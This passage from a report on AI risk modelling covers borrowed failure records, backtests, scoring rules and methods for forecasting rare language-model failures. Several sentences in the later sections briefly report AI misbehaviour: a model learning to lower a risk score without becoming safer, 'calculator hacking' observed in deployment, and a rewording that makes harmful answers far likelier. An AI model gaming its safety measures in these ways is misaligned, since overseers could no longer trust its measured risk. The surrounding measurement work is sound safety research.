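The borrowed average of 1 in 25 or 1 in 50 doesn't reflect that difference, because it treats every flight as equally risky. Near misses from the Shuttle itself were more informative, even though it had not yet had a disaster. The calculation was meant only to illustrate a method, it was made by people who knew which joint had failed, and its 90% interval for erosion at 31°F was wide, running from about 50% to 100%. But all the erosion data existed before the launch.

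In the warehouse, the equivalent of an eroded ring might be a product that the robot misread and a packer caught in time. Loss records omit such cases because they cost little, and the cases may depend on conditions, such as poor light or new packaging, that don't show up in an average over all runs.

### What no failures can show

Feynman also collected estimates for the Shuttle's three liquid-fuel main engines, which are a useful contrast because they had a test record of their own. In about 250,000 seconds of operation they had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess amounted to a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission.

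Other people's estimates varied widely. No Shuttle was lost to an engine failure, and the table gives the chance of that result under each estimate. "Failure" here means the loss of a Shuttle.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per flight | Expected failures in 135 flights | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent engineer | 1 to 2 in 100 | 1.4 to 2.7 | 26% to 7% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 0.45 | 64% |
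| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The highest estimate is 2,000 times the lowest, and thirty years of flights were too few to rule out any of them at the usual 5% level. Management's figure has the best score in the table, but any estimate close to zero scores well until the first failure, so the score doesn't make the figure credible. Management also gave the same figure for the Shuttle as a whole, which failed twice.

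### Risk that changed along the way

Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights ended in loss, an average of about 1 in 68, but the risk on any one flight may never have been at that level. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used a detailed risk model from the end of the programme to estimate the risk of earlier flights. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after the accidents, and ended almost ten times lower than it began.

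*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares those results with forecasts. The hindsight estimate for the first flight is 1 in 12, while the estimate was 1 in 35 in one earlier analysis and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 in another. Redesign after Challenger reduced the total risk by about 40%. Later, when the vehicle already had a long flight record, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam in order to comply with a workplace-safety directive. This small change raised the risk by about 80% because more debris hit the orbiter.

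The hindsight estimate is also uncertain. If the risk had been a constant 1 in 12 per flight, the Shuttle would have had only a 12% chance of surviving its first 24 flights, as it did. Either the early crews were lucky, or the model, whose builders knew about both accidents, overstates the early risk.

If it is even roughly right, the first adjustment to the booster record should be reconsidered. Leaving out each rocket's early failures gives a failure rate for mature rockets, but the Shuttle was new. Benjamin and colleagues found that a launch vehicle's total risk typically halves after about 40 flights, as engineers find and remove hidden faults. Early failures were therefore some of the most relevant data in the record.

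Stand-ins can also overstate risk. The Thor rocket failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year. Its successor, Delta, used the same technology with the unreliable parts replaced, and engineers had dealt with most of the faults behind Thor's early failures before Delta first flew. A forecast for Delta based on Thor's first year would have been far too pessimistic. A modeller needs to ask whether the target inherits a design that others have already debugged. For example, a new AI system in a familiar robot could inherit a reliable gripper but use entirely new vision software.

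### Do estimates built from parts do better?

Engineers can break an accident into smaller events, find a probability for each, and combine them, which avoids having to choose one similar machine. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the risk of severe accidents at US nuclear power plants. The approach still needs records, but of valves and pumps rather than whole reactors.

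The study predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three commercial accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000, four times the predicted rate. They classify only Fukushima as a known risk. Poor diagnostic equipment in the control room contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, which the study's calculation had not covered. Chernobyl began with human actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover.

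The causes of the accidents are better evidence against the study than their number. At the predicted rate, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 0.75 accidents on average, and three or more about 4% of the time. The 95% interval for the observed rate runs from one accident in about 1,700 reactor-years to one in about 24,000, which just includes the prediction. These reactor-years also don't allow a strict test, since the forecast was for American reactors and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

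Benjamin and colleagues also suggest that the early risk might have been ten times the forecast, because the first two accidents occurred within 4,000 reactor-years. This comparison is weaker, since ending the count soon after an accident gives a high rate even if the accident was bad luck.

More broadly, they find that causes missing from a model can matter more than errors in the ones it includes. They estimate that just before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle's actual risk was about 5 times what a detailed analysis would have shown. The factor was about 3 for the early Atlas rocket, 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, and 1 for Delta. Building a model from parts avoids a bad analogy between whole machines, but the model still omits any causes its builders didn't think of.

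### Bank capital

Basel II, a set of international capital rules, included an option called the Advanced Measurement Approach. It let a bank use its own model to decide how much capital to hold against operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, failed systems, lawsuits and similar events. The capital had to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. No bank had nearly enough history to estimate that, so banks added other firms' losses to their own data.

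A large bank's loss may be too big for a small one, so the modeller has to scale it. One simple rule is

adjusted loss = original loss × (own size / other bank's size)^b,

where b sets how strongly losses grow with size. With b = 0 size makes no difference, and with b = 1 a bank a tenth as large has losses a tenth as large. The modeller then has to choose a tail index for the adjusted losses.

In an invented example, a large bank has a 10% chance each year of a loss above $1 million, and losses beyond that follow a power law. A bank one tenth as large borrows the large bank's loss record and keeps the frequency unchanged. The table gives the loss that the small bank would exceed in one year out of a thousand.

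| Scaling exponent b | Tail index 1.2 | Tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $46 million | $316 million |
| 0.25 | $26 million | $178 million |
| 1 | $4.6 million | $32 million |

Both tail indices fall within the range that Chen and Wang found for banks' operational losses, so the same borrowed data can support capital figures that differ by a factor of almost 70.

In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the Basel Committee argued that the complexity of the Advanced Measurement Approach and the wide range of modelling practices had made banks' figures hard to compare. It said they had also increased the variation in risk-weighted assets (the totals from which regulators work out required capital) and eroded confidence in the resulting capital ratios. The Committee proposed removing the internal-model option, and the final rules of 2017 did so.

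Finextra's *Basel Committee issues proposed revisions to the operational risk capital framework*, a copy of the Committee's announcement, describes the replacement, which combines an indicator calculated from a bank's financial statements with the bank's own past losses. Banks no longer choose which outside losses to use or how to scale them. Regulators still infer a bank's risk of extreme losses partly from its size, but they use the same formula for every bank.

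Some practitioners thought this went too far. *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* reports their view that the Committee's "tantrum-like reaction" lacked evidence, although it accepts that the old approach had well-documented problems. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. When banks with similar risks get very different results, some of their models must be wrong, but this doesn't show which ones, or that a standard formula is more accurate.

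Outcomes could hardly have shown whether the banks' tail estimates were accurate. A bank whose losses would exceed its capital once in 100 years, ten times as often as the rules allowed, would still have a 90% chance of getting through a decade without such a loss. Regulators lost confidence in the approach before anyone could learn how accurate the estimates were. A reviewer of an AI risk model will probably be in the same position, but can at least run the test that the banks' models failed, which is to give the same records to two teams and see how much their answers differ.

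### Which cases people remember

All of these cases except the booster rate make borrowed and calculated estimates look too optimistic. But people choose such cases largely because something went wrong. Benjamin and colleagues, for example, explicitly look at programmes with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses. Choosing cases this way helps show what analysts overlook, but it exaggerates how often they are wrong.

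Suppose 100 programmes each make 20 flights, and every one has correctly estimated its accident risk at 1 in 200 per flight. About ten will have an accident, and each of those will have an observed rate of at least 1 in 20, ten times its estimate. A researcher who studied only those ten would conclude that engineers underestimate risk by a factor of ten or more, although all 100 estimates were right.

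At the National Academies workshop, Gesmann described how insurers had estimated the risk of mid-air collisions between airliners before any had happened. A simple Bayesian model gave a chance of about 14% in any one year. From 1955 to 2015 there were 11 collisions with more than 100 deaths, or about 18% a year, and Gesmann concluded that the estimate was not bad.

The match is less impressive on inspection. Eleven events are compatible with an expected number anywhere from 5 to 20. The forecast was for collisions, but the count includes only those that killed more than 100 people. The forecast also used a constant annual probability, although air traffic grew enormously over those 60 years. If the estimate was right for the first few years, it should have been much too low by the end unless flying became safer at about the same pace. An insurer also told this story decades later, and people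 seldom retell forecasts that missed.

### What a fair backtest needs

A backtest compares an estimate with outcomes that the modeller did not use to make it. Jackson and colleagues list validation among the open problems of AI risk modelling, but its basic requirements are familiar from other kinds of forecasting.

The modeller has to fix the estimate in advance. For the warehouse, that means writing a dated document that lists the source, the borrowing weight, the failure weight, the tail index and the version of the robot they apply to. The document also has to define the event. If a "disaster" is any incident that costs more than $5,000, a $4,900 incident doesn't count. The document should also specify what will end the test. When the supplier replaces the vision model, the firm closes the old test, keeps its result, and writes down a new estimate. Otherwise the firm will be judging a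 forecast for one machine by the performance of another, as happened with the Shuttle.

A firm needs to know its exposure and whether there is enough of it to assess each severity. Driverless cars show the difficulty well because they can log every mile and be compared with human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and one fatal crash per 100 million (both numbers are invented). An AI driver covers 50 million miles, with 20 injury crashes and no fatal ones. Humans would have had about 50 injury crashes over that distance, so the AI's injury crash rate is between 24% and 62% of theirs, with 95% confidence.

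The evidence on fatal crashes is much less clear. Humans would have had only half a fatal crash on average, and a driver exactly as dangerous as a human would have none 61% of the time. The AI's fatal crash rate could be up to six times the human rate. To show with the same confidence that it is lower, the AI would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Assuming that fatal crashes fall in proportion to injury crashes would again mean estimating the tail of the distribution from its body.

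The last requirement is a scoring rule, chosen beforehand, that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A good rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. The logarithmic score does this. If the estimated chance of a loss is p per flight, and k losses occur in n flights, the penalty is

−[k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. The table applies it to the 110 Shuttle flights after Challenger, as if all the estimates had been made for them. Its last column supposes that Columbia had landed safely.

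| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Penalty with one loss | Penalty with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | 0.001 |

With one loss in the 110 flights, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 scores best and management's 1 in 100,000 scores worst by a wide margin, but with no losses management's estimate scores best. If the true risk was 1 in 100, there was a 33% chance that all 110 flights would land safely and that management's estimate, the worst in the table, would get the best score.

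The choice of scoring rule also matters. The Brier score, another common rule, adds up the squared differences between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a loss, 0 for a safe flight). With one loss in 110 flights, the estimate of 1 in 100 scores 0.991 and the estimate of 1 in 100,000 scores 1.000. The scores differ by less than 1%, although the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. The logarithmic score is better for rare disasters because it heavily penalizes forecasters for giving a near-zero probability to an event that then happens.

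Expected Shortfall is harder to score because no rule that scores it alone gives the true value the best score on average. The firm can score it together with Value at Risk, or score the whole distribution, but either way it still has too few runs in the tail.

Pooling many forecasts helps more. Logarithmic penalties can be added together, so the firm can combine results from successive versions of the robot, and an insurer can combine results from many customers. Suppose an insurer has recorded 200 estimates, each implying an average of 0.5 disasters over the test period. Each result is weak evidence alone, but together the estimates imply 100 disasters. If 160 happen, the estimates are too low overall, provided that the failures are independent rather than, say, 60 of them coming from one faulty update. The insurer also has to register all 200 estimates at the start and report the result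 of every one, including those for customers who had no disasters or stopped using the robot.

A firm with only one AI picking robot can use older machines to test how it chooses, weights and adjusts borrowed records. If it has records for eight earlier kinds of warehouse equipment, it can treat the newest as unknown, build a stand-in from the other seven using only data from before the newest was launched, and compare the forecast with what happened. It can then repeat this for each other kind that has earlier ones to borrow from. The test only shows whether the methods work between older machines. The AI robot may differ from all of them in ways that they don't differ from each other, so a good result is encouraging but less informative than a bad one.

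The firm can then use the robot's own first test to choose between sources, if their estimates are far enough apart. Over 1,000 runs, the robotic pickers' record implies 5 disasters and the AI-vision machines' record implies 20. If the firm sees 8, a result about 50 times as likely under the pickers' rate, it can drop the higher rate with some confidence after a few weeks.

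## Other sources of evidence and what to report

A firm that can run an AI system before relying on it can gather its own evidence to compare with the borrowed data. It can test the system and extrapolate from the results, count its failure-free runs, or ask people who know the technology. Each method can correct a stand-in, but each fails under particular conditions.

### Extrapolating from tests

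Testing works best when each trial takes little time and money, as with a language model or the robot's vision software. Even then, a developer might test a model on a thousand queries and miss a failure that will appear among the millions that users send.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A language model's answers are partly random, so the same query might get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability, p, for every test query. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

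ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = cψ + d.

Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 10,000 or 100,000 should exceed. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect such a line for many distributions.

The warehouse could apply this to labels. Suppose that one label in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of making the vision system choose the wrong product, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. A tenfold increase in labels has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst label in 10,000 should therefore cause an error about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

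Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a lognormal distribution fitted to all the scores.

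However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were within one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real users' prompts marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. They write that the method can fail if the tail doesn't follow a straight line, or if the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. Fitting a better line can't fix the second problem, which is the same as when a failure is missing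 from a borrowed record.

They solve this by training the model until its worst scores do follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. A developer could use this method, but a warehouse that buys a finished robot couldn't. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

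### Making rare failures common

A firm can also test under conditions that make failures more common, then correct for the difference. Suppose one label in 1,000 is damaged in ordinary use, but the firm damages half the labels in a test of 1,000 picks. If the robot fails on 50 of the 500 damaged labels, each failure counts as 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, of a failure. The estimated rate is (50/500)/1,000, or one in 10,000. An ordinary test would need 10,000 picks on average to produce one such failure.

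In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this method, called importance sampling, to language models. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison is weak for the rarest behaviours, because the 10,000 direct samples in the comparison would contain only about one such answer.

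They also found that a harmless-looking rewording can matter more than sampling error. One raised a model's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will fail in use.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, extend the idea to rarer events. They studied a small model trained on children's stories and asked how often it would write something very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cut a story short, let the model write a new ending, and kept or rejected the result in a way that favoured difficult text. They then reweighted the stories to recover the model's ordinary probabilities. Using about as much generated text as 4.2 million direct samples, the method reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling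 did.

These estimates had no independent check where direct sampling found nothing. Doubling the length of the search changed some of them by about their own size, and Dorman and colleagues conclude that they are probably right to within an order of magnitude. The main results also come from a single prompt. But the search found a kind of failure that was missing from the training stories, in which the model sometimes repeated one syllable dozens of times and gave the result a high probability.

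### Replaying past use

A developer that already has a similar system in use can test a new one on real requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted the same kinds in real traffic.

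The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases and found in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in how tools behave.

They also compared the simulation with a very simple lookalike, the previous model's rate. The simulation did better on 11 of 20 categories, but it did not do better on average by the score they had chosen in advance. Rates changed by at least half in 11 categories, and the simulation did better on eight of those. The previous model's rate is therefore hard to beat when little changes, but a modeller can't know beforehand which rates will stay the same.

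### From outputs to losses

All these methods estimate how often a system produces a certain output. A risk model also has to include what happens after that output. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about capability scores, which it describes as inputs to a risk model rather than its result.

If the robot misreads one label in 1,000 and makes a million picks a year, it will misread about 1,000 labels a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies volume by failure rate in the same way. If a packer catches 95% of the misreads and each wrong delivery costs $500, the annual loss is $25,000. Without the packer it is $500,000, even though the robot's misread rate is the same. The result also depends on whether stopping to ask for help counts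 as a failure, since the robot has not read the label but has not sent out the wrong goods either.

The assumption that the packer catches 95% of errors also needs evidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends running the same test with a safeguard on and off, and using the cautious end of each result's range. If the packer misses 5 of 100 planted errors, the 95% upper limit on the share missed is about 10%. At that limit, the annual loss could be about $51,000.

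### What failure-free runs can show

Suppose the supplier ran the robot for 1,000 picks before delivery and saw no extreme delay. If the true rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For n runs,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Here the limit is 0.3%. *R-BED* gives the exact number of clean trials needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a given level, which is 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

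Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one public benchmark, is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but it barely distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 44%. Halving the odds of the higher rate would take almost 1,400 clean prompts, and if both rates were ten times lower, it would take ten times as many.

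The rule assumes that runs are independent and that future use resembles past use. If 10% of next year's goods come in packaging that the supplier never tested, the 1,000 clean picks give no limit for those goods. The robot could fail on all of them, so the overall limit rises from 0.3% to about 10.3%. The rule also doesn't limit how large the first failure could be.

A clean test record can still be evidence against a borrowed rate. If the new robot had the 0.5% rate of extreme delays borrowed from older robotic pickers, the supplier would have had less than a 1% chance of completing 1,000 picks without one. Either the new robot is better or the supplier's test was easier than real work. Before lowering the rate, the firm should ask which labels and packaging the supplier used.

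### Asking experts

Experts are most useful when the firm can neither borrow relevant data nor test for the failure. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration, which makes an expert's answer more than an informal opinion.

The organiser first defines a quantity that someone could later measure, such as the share of the robot's first 10,000 picks that will take longer than 30 minutes. Each expert gives a median and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value, then revises both after a discussion, much as in the ransomware study.

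To calibrate the experts, the organiser also asks questions with known answers, such as how often pickers at other warehouses jammed last year. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should contain about nine of the true values. An expert whose ranges contain only five is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would get five or fewer about 0.2% of the time. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method that gives more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow.

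The organiser must then pool the answers. If three experts estimate the failure rate at 0.1%, 1% and 3%, the ordinary average is 1.4% and the geometric mean is 0.7%. An insurer that thinks each expert equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, because that gives the expected number of failures. It should also keep the three answers, since a failure rate of 3% might call for a different contract.

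Like simulated experts, human experts who are well calibrated on ordinary questions may not be well calibrated on rare failures. Without data on such failures, they tend to reason from the same few analogies. If all three are thinking of driverless forklifts, their agreement adds little to the forklift record, and combining their estimates with that record counts the same evidence twice. The organiser should therefore ask each expert to name the cases behind an estimate before giving it. Experts add more when they know how something works. For example, an engineer who has rebuilt a collapsed aisle knows how long rebuilding takes, whatever caused the collapse.

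### Matching the estimate to the decision

A modeller should first identify the decision the estimate will inform and what result would change it, because an estimate that is good enough for one decision can be useless for another.

| Decision | Role of the stand-in | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two designs | Enough where both designs resemble the source | The ranking, and what would reverse it |
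| Pricing a capped policy | Enough once tests or experience support the frequency | A range of prices |
| Setting capital | Informs a scenario | The loss in each scenario |
| Judging a catastrophic-risk threshold | Suggests scenarios and gives warning | Bounds and assumptions, with no single number |

Records of mechanical failures are probably enough to choose between two robots that have different grippers but the same vision system. If the vision systems differ, those records are irrelevant, and the firm should test both systems on the same difficult labels.

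A capped policy is easier to price than an uncapped loss because the insurer doesn't pay for losses above the cap. Suppose a disaster costs at least $10,000, with a Pareto tail, and the policy pays up to $50,000 per disaster.

| Tail index | Average payment with the limit | Average loss without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $14,800 | $15,000 |
| 2 | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | $21,100 | $30,000 |
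| 1.2 | $23,800 | $60,000 |
| 1 | $26,100 | infinite |

The average payment less than doubles over the whole table, whereas raising the disaster rate from 0.5% to 2% quadruples the price. The insurer should therefore focus on the frequency, which it can learn about fairly quickly. Trout and colleagues recommend performance tests for this, and also suggest working with model providers to track how much each customer uses the AI.

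Capital is harder because it has to cover a very bad year for the whole portfolio, including a failure that many customers share. A scenario can replace part of the calculation. If 400 insured warehouses use the same vision software and each policy pays at most $50,000 a year, a faulty update can cost the insurer up to $20 million, whatever the tail index. An insurer that wants to survive all but the worst year in a thousand needs to hold that amount if such an update has more than a 0.1% chance of happening each year. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without such an update to show that the chance is lower, so it is prudent to hold the capital or exclude the loss. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures at model providers for now, and propose mutual insurers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops for the most extreme risks.

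Even a very large test may not show whether a model meets a catastrophic-risk threshold. Suppose a model passes 100,000 independent tests without giving dangerous help, and users will send 10 million similar requests a year. The upper limit on the rate is 3 in 100,000, which allows anywhere from zero to 300 dangerous answers a year. A borrowed distribution can't narrow that range unless it comes from a source where catastrophes have the same causes, and no such record exists for the most serious AI risks.

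Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which regulators compare developers' risk estimates with thresholds set in advance. A regulator with no figure to compare might guess, but a range can serve in place of a single number if the assumption behind each end is stated. If the whole range is above the threshold, the regulator can refuse approval. If the threshold falls inside the range, the estimate doesn't justify approval, and reporting a midpoint would hide that. A range wholly below the threshold is still weak support for approval if the sources behind it lack the relevant causes.

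Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them use both probability estimates and firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They think such guarantees are hard to give for today's AI models because nobody fully understands how the models work. But a guarantee can sometimes come from something other than the AI. For example, a fence that cuts a robot's power when someone opens the gate protects people however badly the robot's vision system performs.

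### What the rules ask for

Regulations offer modellers little guidance on these choices. According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice calls on signatories to carry out both systemic risk estimation and systemic risk modelling. These provisions apply to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. They list California's SB 53 among frameworks that recommend risk assessments for frontier developers but leave most of the method undefined.

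On that account, neither document settles whether a developer may borrow a distribution or how it should report the tail. A developer that borrows one should therefore explain the choice in enough detail for others to challenge it. It is sensible for a warehouse to do the same, even though the Code's provisions are not aimed at companies that only buy a robot.

### A completed reporting form

The firm fills in this form before the robot starts work. The entries are illustrative, and the results come from varying the assumptions together, as in the earlier sensitivity analysis.

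| Item | Entry for the picking robot |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use the robot only if the 99.9% ES of picking time is below 300 minutes |
| Source | Older robotic pickers for ordinary times and an extreme-delay rate of 0.5%; AI-vision machines for a rate of 2% |
| Assumptions | Runs are independent; labels and packaging stay the same; extreme delays follow a Pareto tail |
| Adjustments | Belt jams removed, because the new robot has no belt; extreme delays added as a separate component |
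| Parameters set by judgment | Failure weight 2% (range 0.5% to 2%); shortest extreme delay 20 minutes (20 to 30); tail index 2 (1.5 to 3) |
| Range of results | 179 minutes at the starting values; 51 to 663 across the ranges |
| Failure found in neither source | Product mix-ups on 0.05% of runs, each taking eight hours to fix, would raise the 179 minutes to 366 |
| Conflicting evidence | Another warehouse's older robots had extreme failures on only 0.05% of runs. The supplier's 1,000 picks had none, but used undamaged labels and standard packaging |
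| Not covered | Wrong items sent to customers, injuries, and failures that stop several robots at once |
| Decision supported | Use the robot only if a person takes over any pick after four hours, which keeps the ES below 240 minutes in every case above |
| Revise | Six months after the first run, or earlier if the vision model or packaging changes, a takeover comes late, or an extreme delay has a cause found in neither source. Also revise if the first 500 runs contain 4 or fewer extreme delays, or 17 or more (about a 5% chance if the failure weight is 2%) |
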